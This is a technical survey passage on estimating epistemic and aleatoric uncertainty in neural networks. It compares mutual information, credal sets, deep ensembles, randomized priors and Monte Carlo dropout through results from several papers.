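*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that mutual information only estimates how much a prediction's entropy would fall with unlimited data, though researchers often treat the two as equal, and that the estimate can be highly inaccurate. For the untossed coin, mutual information is 0.28 bits. If the coin is fair, the entropy of the next toss is 1 bit before any tosses and 1 bit after unlimited tosses, so the true reduction is zero. If the coin always lands heads, the true reduction is 1 bit. The 0.28 figure is the average reduction over all the coins the prior allows, and it is correct only as an average and only if the prior is correct. The paper also explains that mutual information has still been useful for choosing which examples to label because it approximates how much the next observation will reduce uncertainty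 about the model's parameters, although that is not always the uncertainty that matters for a given prediction.

Some alternatives compare members with one another instead of with their mean. Gillis and Trappenberg describe one from 2023 that averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the quantity inside the formula for $I$, over all pairs of members. For the two confident pairs in the table, it gives 1.27 bits. Moving their predictions to 0.99 and 0.01 raises it to 3.25 bits, while mutual information rises only from 0.53 to 0.92. The pairwise measure has no upper limit, so a single member that gives a class almost zero probability can dominate the score. A symmetric version has a limit but responds less strongly to disagreement. Gillis and Trappenberg do not use these differences to name a best measure, because performance depends on the ensemble and the kind of shift.

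### How far the two estimates separate in practice

Wimmer (2025), in *Representing and Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, points out that nobody can observe the true uncertainty of a prediction, so researchers have to test measures of it indirectly. For example, they can alter the data in a way that should affect one kind of uncertainty and see which estimate changes.

Wimmer and colleagues increased the training set from 1% to 100% of the available images in two datasets, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They estimated uncertainty with deep ensembles of ten networks and with a Laplace approximation, a Bayesian method that samples weights around a single trained network. The epistemic estimate fell as the training set grew, as it should. But in three of the four combinations of data and method, the aleatoric estimate also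 started high and fell, although the noise in the images had not changed. The epistemic estimate was also quite low overall for the smallest training sets, when the networks performed poorly.

They also trained networks to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them irregular polygons, which belong to neither class. Both methods registered more uncertainty. The Laplace approximation put almost all of the increase into the epistemic estimate, while the deep ensemble raised both the epistemic and aleatoric estimates. The ensemble's result matters for the fourth premise because it didn't fit the pattern described in influential work from 2017. According to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, that work held that epistemic uncertainty increases on inputs far from the training data and that aleatoric uncertainty does not.

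In a much larger test, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*) applied the entropy split to twelve methods, including deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They measured the rank correlation between the split's two estimates, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10.

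Some correlation is expected. Ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones, so a network has less experience with them and should show more of both kinds of uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this unavoidable correlation is at most 0.45. They also found two scores that worked for their separate purposes and had a correlation of only 0.15. One was an ordinary network's uncertainty, and the other measured distance from the training data in the network's internal representation. The data therefore allow much better separation than the entropy split achieves.

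When mutual information and mean entropy have a correlation of 0.9 or more, a learner that abstains on the images with the highest mutual information will abstain on many of the same images as one that uses mean entropy. Those abstentions may still prevent errors, but preventing errors is then weak evidence that the score measures missing knowledge. Mucsányi and colleagues found that even for detecting unfamiliar inputs, where disagreement should have an advantage, scores based on disagreement were often not the best summary of a given set of members' predictions.

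### The bias that disagreement leaves out

The criticisms so far concern how to summarise the differences between members. *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) addresses errors that produce no differences. A model's expected squared error has three parts: noise, the variance of its predictions, and the square of their bias, which is the distance between the average prediction and the truth. Noise is aleatoric. Variance and bias both come from a lack of knowledge, but disagreement can reflect only variance.

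The bias shows up in the estimates as aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose a journey takes 10 minutes on average with a variance of 1, and every member predicts 7. Each member learns its variance from the gaps between its predictions and the observed times. The average squared gap is $3^2 + 1 = 10$, so a member that fits the data well will give a variance of 10. The split then shows an aleatoric uncertainty of 10 and an epistemic uncertainty of 0. Only 1 of that 10 is noise, and a better model could remove the other 9. A user who trusted the split would conclude that the journey was very unpredictable and that there was nothing to learn.

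Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated the effect on artificial data generated from a known curve. The curve oscillates sharply on the left, where the data have almost no noise, and is simple on the right, where the data are very noisy. A deep ensemble of ten networks missed the oscillations because regularization, the part of training that favours simpler functions, had smoothed them away. On the left, the aleatoric estimate was too high and the epistemic estimate stayed low, even though the networks were clearly wrong. These networks could have represented the curve, so realizability alone does not prevent the problem.

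Members can also agree when the data lack an important measurement. Suppose parts from one factory fail 10% of the time and parts from another fail 90% of the time, but the data don't record the factory. If half the parts come from each, every well-trained member will predict a failure probability of 0.5, so the mutual information will be zero. Recording the factory would cut the average entropy from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) analyses omitted variables of this kind and finds that, for a yes-or-no outcome, omitting one generally distorts both the prediction and its estimated noise.

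Disagreement may miss part of the variance as well. Jiménez and colleagues trained networks on 20 independently generated datasets, with ten random initializations for each, to measure how much predictions vary when both the data and the training run change. The members of a deep ensemble all train on one dataset, and their disagreement was smaller than this reference variance. The other methods tested also underestimated it.

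Jain and Bates agree that a deep ensemble captures only the randomness of training, but they defend it because this randomness accounts for most of the variance. They compared ensembles trained on the original data with ensembles trained on randomly reweighted data, and the random seed contributed more to mutual information than the reweighting did across various classification tasks. The two papers are compatible, since an estimate can include most of the variance and still be too low. But the defence does not cover bias, because the theory of Jain and Bates rules it out by assuming a well-specified model. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound on the reducible uncertainty and checking for bias separately on held-out data. High disagreement is therefore a better reason to abstain than low disagreement is to answer, since the actual uncertainty may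 be higher than the estimate.

### Sets of predictions in place of distributions

Wimmer and colleagues also question whether a probability distribution can represent ignorance, since a uniform distribution looks the same whether the learner knows nothing or knows that all the possibilities are equally common. An alternative is a credal set, which is a set of possible predictions with no claim about which are more likely. A simple way to build one is to find the lowest and highest probability that any ensemble member gives each class, then include every prediction within those limits.

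With two classes, a credal set is an interval, and its width is a natural measure of epistemic uncertainty. The two confident pairs in the table above give an interval from 0.1 to 0.9, with a width of 0.8. The other three cases have a width of zero, so this measure cannot detect confident errors either. A learner that knows nothing about a coin has an interval from 0 to 1 and gets the maximum score, as Wimmer and colleagues thought it should. The disadvantage is that a single member can greatly widen the interval. If nine members give 0.9 and one gives 0.1, the width is still 0.8, while mutual information falls from 0.53 to 0.21.

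Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared the two representations using the same members for both, so any difference in the results had to come from the representation or the measure. They produced the members in six ways, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and a Bayesian neural network, and repeated every experiment ten times. Three measures treated the members as a distribution: mutual information, the variance of each class probability, and the Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far the members lie from a central prediction. The other three used credal sets. Maximum mean imprecision is the widest probability interval for any class or group of classes. The generalized Hartley measure takes account of how many classes the set leaves plausible. The entropy difference is the highest entropy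 in the set minus the lowest.

The table shows some of their results, averaged over the six ways of producing ensemble members. The abstention score is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of inputs rejected, with a maximum of 1. Camelyon17 is a set of medical tissue images, and the ones used here come from hospitals whose scanners were absent from training. The detection score is the probability that networks trained only on CIFAR-10 give a photograph of a house number a higher uncertainty score than a CIFAR-10 test image.

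| Measure | Representation | Abstention, CIFAR-10 | Abstention, shifted Camelyon17 | Detecting house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | distribution | 0.981 | 0.964 | 0.766 |
| Class variance | distribution | 0.982 | 0.967 | 0.769 |
| Wasserstein distance | distribution | 0.982 | 0.968 | 0.817 |
| Generalized Hartley | credal set | 0.982 | 0.968 | 0.830 |
| Maximum mean imprecision | credal set | 0.982 | 0.968 | 0.804 |
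| Entropy difference | credal set | 0.976 | 0.961 | 0.780 |

Neither representation was better throughout. In statistical tests on abstention, the Wasserstein distance performed best, but the differences between the averages were tiny. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the shared predictions, since the networks are already accurate and different measures often reject much the same inputs. The differences were larger for detecting house numbers, where mutual information had the lowest score. Replacing it with the Wasserstein distance, while keeping the distribution, raised the score by 0.05. Switching from that to the best credal measure added only another 0.01.

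The entropy difference gives weak results because it can assign a narrow interval the same score as a wide one. With two classes, the probability intervals from 0.5 to 1 and from 0 to 1 both get the maximum score of 1 bit, because both include 0.5, where entropy is 1 bit, and 1, where it is zero. The generalized Hartley measure avoids this problem but has to consider every possible group of classes. There are 1,024 groups for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and about $10^{301}$ for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so Wang and colleagues consider the measure impractical when there are many classes.

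## Deep ensembles and where their disagreement comes from

A measure of disagreement can only summarise existing differences between an ensemble's members. In a deep ensemble, those differences come only from the random seed, which sets each network's starting weights and the order of its training data.

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed deep ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which were slower to train and harder to implement. Engineers had long used ensembles of networks to improve accuracy, but it wasn't obvious that they would also give good estimates of uncertainty. One aim was to check whether a network "knows what it knows", in the sense that it is more uncertain on inputs from an unfamiliar dataset. This test is looser than the KWIK definition.

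### The procedure

1. Choose a network that outputs a probability distribution, and train it with a proper scoring rule as the loss.
2. Create $M$ copies of the network with independent random starting weights. The recommended default is $M = 5$.
3. Train each copy separately on the whole training set, in its own random order.
4. Optionally, use adversarial training. For each training example, add a copy with the same label whose input has moved slightly in a direction that increases the loss.
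5. For a new input, average the $M$ predicted distributions.

A proper scoring rule is a loss whose expected value is lowest when the predicted distribution is the true one. If 70% of a certain kind of photograph contain a tank, the average of the usual loss, $-\log p$ for the outcome that occurs, is lowest when the network gives tanks a probability of 0.7. Each member therefore has a reason to represent aleatoric uncertainty in its own output. In regression, the network outputs a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, and training minimises

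$$\frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}.$$

A larger variance reduces the cost of an error in the second term but increases the first.

The learned variance was important. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared the full method, on 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, with a common shortcut that trains five networks on squared error and uses only the spread of their predictions. The shortcut gave worse uncertainty estimates.

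The third step departs from the older practice of bagging, which trains each member on examples drawn at random with replacement. Ensembles of decision trees usually get their variety this way. A sample as large as the original dataset contains about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their networks perform worse, and that random starting weights and shuffling gave the networks enough variety without it.

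On ImageNet, a single network misclassified 22.2% of photographs, an ensemble of five misclassified 19.1%, and an ensemble of ten misclassified 18.7%, so most of the gain came from the first five networks. In another test, networks trained on handwritten digits were shown letters. They generally disagreed more on letters that looked unlike any digit, and least on "I", which looks like a 1.

### What the random seed changes

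The training loss of a neural network isn't convex, or bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Many different weight settings fit the data about equally well, so different seeds can lead to different solutions. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) examined whether these solutions also give different predictions.

Fort and colleagues trained networks of several sizes on CIFAR-10 and compared the classes that pairs of networks predicted. Networks from two stages of one training run made largely similar predictions, while networks from two runs with different seeds made much less similar ones. They also created variants of a single trained network by switching off units or adding random changes to its weights. The variants' predictions stayed close to the original network's, even though their weights could be far from its weights. On photographs of house numbers, which were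 unlike anything in the training data, the average divergence among five predictors was 0.384 for separate seeds, 0.153 for predictors from one training run and 0.034 for the least varied kind of random change.

The starting weights and the order of the data both contributed to these differences, but the starting weights contributed more. Even two runs with the same starting weights and data order ended with slightly different predictions on graphics processors, though they gave identical predictions on Google's TPU chips.

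Fort and colleagues found barriers of high loss along straight lines between solutions, but they also constructed curved paths between solutions along which the loss stayed low. Gillis and Trappenberg's summary of this work, that barriers of high loss separate the solutions, holds for the straight lines but not for the curved paths. Along a curved path, the accuracy hardly changed but the predictions did. A continuous range of functions therefore fits the data, and an ensemble of five is a small sample from it.

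The members' mistakes also coincide more often than they would by chance. Two ten-class networks with 90% accuracy and unrelated mistakes would predict different classes on about 19% of images. Fort and colleagues derived the general formula for this limit and found that even separately trained networks disagreed less often than it predicts.

These experiments show that different seeds produce different functions, but not that the functions differ on inputs whose answers the data don't determine. A learner that abstains when the ensemble members disagree needs them to differ on those inputs.

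### A case in which disagreement works

For linear models without noise, it is possible to prove that they do. Suppose each member is a linear model with weights $w$, and gradient descent reduces its squared error on the training examples $(x_i, y_i)$. With a step size of $\eta$, each step is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)\, x_i .$$

The change in $w$ is a sum of multiples of the training inputs, so it always lies in their span. Training can't alter the part of $w$ outside the span, which keeps its random starting value. Inside the span, training brings $w$ to the true weights $w^*$, because the data are noiseless and the true rule is linear. A member that started at $w^0$ therefore ends at

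$$w = w^*_{\parallel} + w^0_{\perp},$$

where $\parallel$ marks the part inside the span and $\perp$ the part outside it. The first part is the same for all members. If the starting weights are independent, with a mean of zero and a variance of $\sigma^2$, the variance of the prediction at $x$ across seeds is

$$\mathrm{Var}(w \cdot x) = \mathrm{Var}(w^0 \cdot x_{\perp}) = \sigma^2\, \lVert x_{\perp} \rVert^2 .$$

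This is $\sigma^2$ times the squared length of the part of $x$ outside the span.

In the earlier KWIK example, the learner observed an output of 2 for (1, 0, 0) and −1 for (0, 1, 0). Every member now has first and second weights of 2 and −1, but its third weight is still at its random starting value. The table shows three members whose third weights started at 0.5, −1.2 and 0.3.

| Input | Members' predictions | Variance across seeds | KWIK learner |
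|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 0) | 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (3, 2, 0.01) | 4.005, 3.988, 4.003 | $0.0001\sigma^2$ | ⊥ |
| (3, 2, 5) | 6.5, −2, 5.5 | $25\sigma^2$ | ⊥ |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.5, −1.2, 0.3 | $\sigma^2$ | ⊥ |

A learner that abstains whenever the members differ at all abstains exactly where the KWIK learner does, and at most three times. If the starting weights have a normal distribution and the prior on the weights is that same distribution, the members are samples from the exact posterior, so the variance is also the correct Bayesian one.

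Two members are enough if whoever chooses the inputs doesn't know their starting weights. But the KWIK definition allows an adversary to choose the inputs, and the adversary could pick one on which both members happen to agree. Suppose the learner has observed only (1, 0, 0), and the second and third weights are 0.4 and 0.5 for one member and 0.8 and −1.2 for the other. Both then predict 8.8 for the input (0, 17, 4), although the observation doesn't constrain the answer at all. To rule out such coincidences, there must be more members than unseen directions. An ensemble of five can cover only four unseen directions, and a large model usually has far more.

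### Three ways for the result to fail

The first is weight decay, a common addition to the training loss that penalises large weights. It multiplies every weight by slightly less than one at each step, and the data counteract this shrinkage only inside the span. Outside it, if each step removes 0.1% of a weight, less than 0.005% of the starting value remains after 10,000 steps. The penalised loss has a single lowest point, so all members converge to it and predict approximately 4 for the input (3, 2, 5), as ordinary regression did earlier, although the data allow any value of $w_3$. Starting every member at zero has much the same effect. In neural networks, the loss isn't convex, so weight decay still leaves many solutions and members can still disagree. But it can remove the disagreement that came from directions the data don't constrain.

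Noisy labels can also make the members agree on an answer that the data did not determine. Suppose noise makes the observed output for (1, 0, 0) 2.6 when the true value is 2. Every member fits the observation exactly and gets a first weight of 2.6. They all predict $3 \times 2.6 - 2 = 5.8$ for (3, 2, 0), where the correct output is 4. The variance is zero, so the learner answers. A KWIK algorithm for noisy data would have waited for repeated observations before answering.

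Members can also disagree on the right inputs but by too little. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.1$ and $w_3$ is 10, the members' predictions for (0, 0, 1) will be within a few tenths of zero and will all be wrong by about 10. A threshold of zero would still catch this input, but in practice training stops before the fit is perfect, so the members differ slightly everywhere and the threshold has to be above zero. Any useful threshold then depends on how $\sigma$ compares with the size of the weights that the data don't determine. Engineers usually choose $\sigma$ to make training run smoothly, not to express a belief about those weights.

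### Giving each member its own prior

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) offers an answer to the problem of weight decay. Each member is the sum of two functions, one that training adjusts and one that is random and stays fixed. In the linear example, let the fixed function of member $m$ have weights $p_m$. The trainable weights have to make up the difference between the fixed function and the data, so they fit $y_i - p_m \cdot x_i$. If the decay is weak, it has little effect inside the span but still drives the trainable weights to zero outside it. The fixed weights do not shrink, so the two functions together have the weights

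$$w^*_{\parallel} + p_{m\perp}.$$

The variance is again $\sigma^2 \lVert x_\perp \rVert^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is now the variance of the fixed weights. If the three fixed functions had third weights of 0.5, −1.2 and 0.3, the members would make the same predictions as in the table above.

Anchored ensembles achieve something similar by changing the penalty so that it pulls each member towards its own random draw from the prior instead of towards zero. For linear models, the two methods are mathematically equivalent. Gillis and Trappenberg credit anchored ensembles to Pearce and others (2020), who they say showed that anchoring members to these draws turns training into approximate posterior inference.

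With either method, the designer still has to choose how large the random functions should be, and this choice determines how much the members disagree on an unfamiliar input. To account for noisy labels as well, each member can train on its own copy of the labels with fresh random noise of variance $\tau^2$ added. The predictions for (3, 2, 0) will then have a variance of $(9+4)\tau^2 = 13\tau^2$. This matches the uncertainty that noise of that size causes, as calculated earlier for the KWIK learner, but the designer has to know $\tau$. The standard deep ensemble includes none of these additions, so its disagreement depends on whatever differences between members remain after ordinary training.

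### Disagreement and the size of the network

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested ensembles trained in the ordinary way. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction $p$ by $U(p) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, which is zero when one class has probability 1. By this measure, an ensemble's uncertainty is the average uncertainty of its members plus the variance of their predictions, summed over the classes. If there are two classes, and two members give the first a probability of 0.9 while two give it 0.1, the average uncertainty is 0.18 and the variance is 0.32, for a total of 0.5.

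If disagreement between ensemble members reflects a lack of data, it should be higher on shifted images than on familiar ones, even when the members are equally unsure about both. Abe and colleagues tested this with ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Disagreement was higher on the shifted images overall, but among images with the same average uncertainty, the difference was only a few percentage points or not statistically significant. Disagreement had increased because the individual networks were less sure, and it gave almost no further indication that the images were shifted. When they ran exact Bayesian inference on a problem simple enough to allow it, it did produce more disagreement than average uncertainty could explain.

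The comparison concerns averages over many images. Two images with the same average uncertainty can still differ greatly in disagreement, and that difference might help a learner decide which to answer. But the result is evidence against using disagreement as a special detector of unfamiliar inputs, and it is consistent with the high correlations that Mucsányi and colleagues later found between aleatoric and epistemic estimates.

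A second experiment suggested that disagreement might instead indicate how much a bigger network would improve a prediction. The Brier score of a prediction is the sum over classes of the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. For any input, the members' average Brier score minus the ensemble's equals the variance of their predictions, so disagreement is also the improvement from averaging. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four networks with one wider network that had the same overall score, 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection made in the same way. For each image, they calculated how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on one small network. These improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the newer images, which means that averaging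 several small networks helped on largely the same images as using a bigger one.

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, found a mathematical reason for this pattern. They studied random feature models, which resemble neural networks that train only their last layer. A model computes $D$ random functions of the input, called features, and learns a weight for each. When $D$ is larger than the number of training examples $N$, the model can fit the data exactly. The members of an ensemble train on the same data, each with its own random features.

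Dern and colleagues proved that the average of infinitely many such models is the same function as a single model with infinitely many features, $h_\infty$. The variance of a member's prediction $h(x)$ is its expected squared distance from the average, so

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(h(x)\big) = \mathbb{E}\big[(h(x) - h_\infty(x))^2\big].$$

Disagreement at $x$ therefore measures how much we would expect a member's prediction to change if the model had unlimited capacity. The proof needs only mild conditions on the features, which must not take extreme values too often and must be varied enough to fit any set of labels. Features that use the popular ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, technically violate the second condition, but arbitrarily close approximations satisfy it.

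Under a stronger assumption, the variance does have a Bayesian meaning. If the features behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, then

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(h(x)\big) = r_\perp^2(x)\, \frac{\lVert h_\infty \rVert^2}{D-N-1}.$$

Only $r_\perp^2(x)$ depends on the new input. It is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that places a prior directly on functions. Like $\lVert x_\perp \rVert^2$ in the linear example, it is zero at the training inputs and large where they give little information about the answer. An ensemble with such features disagrees most on the inputs where the Gaussian process's predictions are least certain.

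The denominator contains the number of features, so disagreement depends on model size even in this favourable case. With 6 training examples and 200 features, the denominator is 193. With 400 features it is 393, which roughly halves the variance even though the training data and the Gaussian process's posterior variance are unchanged.

The stronger assumption does not fit realistic features. When there are more training examples than input dimensions, a ReLU feature's values on the training inputs can fully determine the feature, including its value on the new input, so that value cannot be treated as independent. In an experiment with 6 training examples and 200 ReLU features, Dern and colleagues found that the ensemble variance and the Gaussian process variance differed substantially across the range of inputs. They conclude that disagreement does not in general correspond to any conventional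 notion of uncertainty.

Unlike random feature models, real networks also learn their features, and Dern and colleagues acknowledge that the theory can't fully explain how real networks behave. In their tests on networks that predicted Californian house prices, ensembles were about as accurate as single networks with the same total number of parameters. This supports the claim about averages, but it is only indirect evidence about what disagreement means.

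### The case for the random seed

Jain and Bates reach a more favourable conclusion by starting from the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate how much a result would vary if someone collected the data again. They give each training example a random positive weight, refit the model, and repeat many times. Their bootstrap estimate of epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information among the refitted models. They prove that the ratio of this estimate to the true Bayesian mutual information approaches one as the number of examples increases.

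The theorem again assumes realizability. It also assumes that different parameter values give different predictions, that the predictions vary smoothly with the parameters, that the prior does not exclude the true values, and that refitting finds the parameters that best fit the weighted data. Jain and Bates say the first two assumptions can seem tenuous for deep networks.

They then used the bootstrap to separate the effect of the data from that of the seed. On CIFAR-10, for example, they created ten weighted versions of the dataset and trained ten networks with different seeds on each. Averaging the ten predictions for each version removes most of the effect of the seed. The mutual information among these averages is the resampling component, and the average mutual information among networks that share a version is the seed component. The two add up to the total bootstrap estimate. An ordinary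 deep ensemble corresponds to the seed component, except that its members train on the original data.

The four datasets were CIFAR-10, ImageNet, ISIC (900 skin lesion images) and AG News (120,000 news articles). ImageNet had only four versions and four seeds because training on it takes a lot of compute. For ISIC and AG News, all the members used the same pretrained network, so errors inherited from it would not appear as disagreement. The slopes in the table are from straight lines through the origin, fitted to the test examples.

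| Dataset | Resampling relative to seed (slope) | Deep ensemble relative to seed (slope) | Rank correlation, ensemble and seed | Deep ensemble as a share of the whole estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 78% |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 61% |
| ISIC | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 54% |
| AG News | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 62% |

The last column is a rough estimate, calculated by dividing the second slope by one plus the first. The seed component was larger than the resampling component on every dataset, and deep ensembles closely matched the seed component in both size and ranking. The true gap between the two components may be even larger, because an average over a few seeds still contains some seed variation. This would produce a resampling slope of about 0.25 with four seeds and 0.1 with ten, even if the data had no effect.

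Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture most of an estimate that is asymptotically correct. But the theorem assumes that only one set of parameters fits the weighted data best, and that refitting finds it. The seed then makes no difference, so the whole estimate comes from resampling. The theorem therefore justifies only the resampling component, which the experiments found to be the smaller one. The larger component, which comes from the seed, exists only because real networks violate the theorem's assumptions.

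A small resampling component is also weak evidence that the data determine the answers. In the linear example with a noisy label, every member fits the observations exactly, so reweighting the observations has no effect. The resampling component is zero even though all the predictions are wrong. Networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly could behave similarly.

### Where the two accounts conflict

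The two theorems are compatible because Jain and Bates consider a fixed model as the data increase without limit, while Dern and colleagues consider fixed data and models with more features than examples. Both groups accept that the disagreement in a deep ensemble comes from random choices in building and training the networks. They differ on whether the amount of disagreement indicates how much data is missing. Jain and Bates treat it as most of the Bayesian epistemic uncertainty. According to Dern and colleagues, it measures the effect of adding capacity and could fall when the learner has learned nothing new.

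Jain and Bates suggest that training a bigger ensemble may be more useful than collecting more data, since the seed contributes more to the uncertainty than the data do. In the linear example, this would be a mistake. Averaging thousands of members would bring the prediction for (0, 0, 1) close to zero, because the random starting weights cancel out. That average would be stable but wrong by the whole of $w_3$, and a single label would correct it. Their advice works when the variation between seeds is itself the error, but not when it is only a sign of something the data never determined.

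Some evidence supports each account. Wimmer and colleagues found that disagreement fell as they added training images, as expected if disagreement reflects a lack of data. Testing the claim about capacity requires keeping the data fixed and changing only the size of the network.

### Less disagreement in larger models

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) begins with experiments on ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. Suppose four networks predict that a journey will take 10, 14, 10 and 14 minutes. The variance of their predictions is 4. If each 10 is averaged with a 14 and each pair counts as one member, both members predict 12 and the variance is zero. The networks still differ, but averaging within the pairs hides the difference. In general, the larger the groups, the less their averages disagree.

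Kirsch trained 24 image networks on CIFAR-10 and grouped them in several ways, from 24 groups of one to 2 groups of twelve. As the groups grew, their mutual information on photographs of house numbers fell towards zero. It also became slightly less effective at distinguishing those photographs from CIFAR-10 images. Kirsch considers this drop in effectiveness large enough to separate a leading method from a basic one.

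He suggests that a wide network may behave like such a group, because it combines the outputs of many internal units. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, with much of its disagreement hidden inside the members. To test this, he trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits and increased the width of their hidden layers. Accuracy stayed about the same, but mutual information fell on ordinary digits, ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing. Because the data had not changed, this fall supports the account based on capacity.

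It is less clear how this affects abstention. In the same experiment, wider networks were slightly better at ranking clothing above digits by uncertainty, even though the average scores for clothing and digits were closer together. A learner could keep this benefit by choosing a new threshold for each network size, but a larger network using a small network's threshold would answer too often. Kirsch also cites Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), who trained similar ensembles on CIFAR-10 and found that detection of unfamiliar inputs became significantly worse, so the ranking is not always preserved.

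If the disagreement is only hidden, it may be recoverable. Kirsch took one of the widest digit networks and learned ten masks, each selecting a subset of its weights. The training objective rewarded masks that differed from one another and still classified the training digits well. The ten resulting networks had nearly as much mutual information as ten separately trained networks of the full width. But their combined entropy was less effective for detecting clothing than the original network's entropy. The amount of disagreement also depended partly on how strongly the objective pushed the masks apart.

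For large pretrained image networks, Kirsch used a simpler method. Many of these networks compute features for separate regions of an image and average them before choosing a class. Removing the averaging gives a prediction for each region, and these predictions can serve as ensemble members. On a newer set of ImageNet photographs, splitting ResNet networks into 49 regions improved the relationship between uncertainty and accuracy but made calibration worse. Adjusting the original network's confidence removed much of the advantage. Regions can also disagree because one contains the object and another only background, rather than because several hypotheses fit the same data. Kirsch calls the results mixed but promising, and notes that recovering disagreement in these ways does not prove that hidden averaging caused it to fall.

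## Monte Carlo dropout

A deep ensemble of five networks takes five times as much training as one network, while Monte Carlo dropout gets all its members from a single network. It builds on dropout, which engineers already used to stop networks from memorising their training examples. For each training example, dropout sets each unit's output to zero with a fixed probability. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed leaving it on and using the variation in the network's predictions for the same input as a measure of uncertainty.

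### The procedure

1. Train a network with weight decay and with dropout before every layer of weights. Let $p$ be the probability of keeping a unit.
2. For a new input, run the network $T$ times, switching off a new random set of units each time.
3. Average the $T$ outputs $\hat y_t$ to get the prediction $\bar y$.
4. Measure how much the outputs vary. For regression, the estimated variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (\hat y_t - \bar y)^2 .$$

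The first term is the variance of the noise in the data, which is the same for every input, and the second is the disagreement between members. In classification, the entropy split described earlier applies to the $T$ predictions. Gal and Ghahramani ran the network 1,000 times to draw their graphs but found that ten times gave a reasonable estimate.

Gal and Ghahramani also trained a small image network on handwritten digits and gave it twelve pictures of a 1 at different rotations. The network classified the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. On the pictures in the middle, the softmax output for a class could be almost anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on which units dropout had turned off. They comment that one would expect a model to ask a person for the label in such a case.

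### Dropout training as approximate inference

An exact Bayesian network would average over all settings of the weights $\omega$ in proportion to their posterior probability, which is far too hard to compute. Variational inference instead takes a simpler family of distributions $q(\omega)$ and looks for the one closest to the posterior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL). This is equivalent to minimising

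$$-\int q(\omega)\log p(Y \mid X,\omega)\,d\omega + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big),$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and outputs and $p(\omega)$ is the prior. The first term is small when weights drawn from $q$ fit the data, and the second is small when $q$ stays close to the prior.

Gal and Ghahramani chose the family of distributions that dropout itself produces. In layer $i$, the random weights are

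$$W_i = M_i\,\mathrm{diag}(z_i), \qquad z_{ij} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{with probability } p_i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$M_i$ is an ordinary weight matrix that training can adjust. Each zero in $z_i$ removes one column of it, which disconnects one unit from the next layer. Three steps then turn the objective into dropout training:

1. Replace the integral with a single random draw of the weights for each training example. The draw is an ordinary dropout pass, and $-\log p$ is the usual loss.
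2. Approximate the KL term. What remains is a sum of squared weights, which is weight decay.
3. Divide by $\tau$ and the number of examples $N$. The result is the average loss plus $\lambda \lVert M \rVert^2$, with $\lambda = p\,l^2/(2N\tau)$, where $1/l$ is the standard deviation of the prior on each weight.

Anyone who has trained a network this way has therefore already done the optimisation. The main argument uses the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a stack of Gaussian processes in which the output of each is the input to the next. Gal and Ghahramani say in their appendix that the argument also works for Bayesian neural networks.

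The second step is the most questionable. Dropout gives each weight only two possible values, whereas the prior spreads its probability over a continuous range, so the KL divergence between them is infinite. Gal and Ghahramani avoid this by starting with two very narrow normal distributions, one around the trained value and one around zero. They set the width to about $10^{-33}$, too small to affect a computer's arithmetic, so the term that would have been infinite becomes a large constant that training can ignore. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani later criticized this reasoning in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, finding that the mismatch between dropout's distribution and the prior leaves the objective ill-defined.

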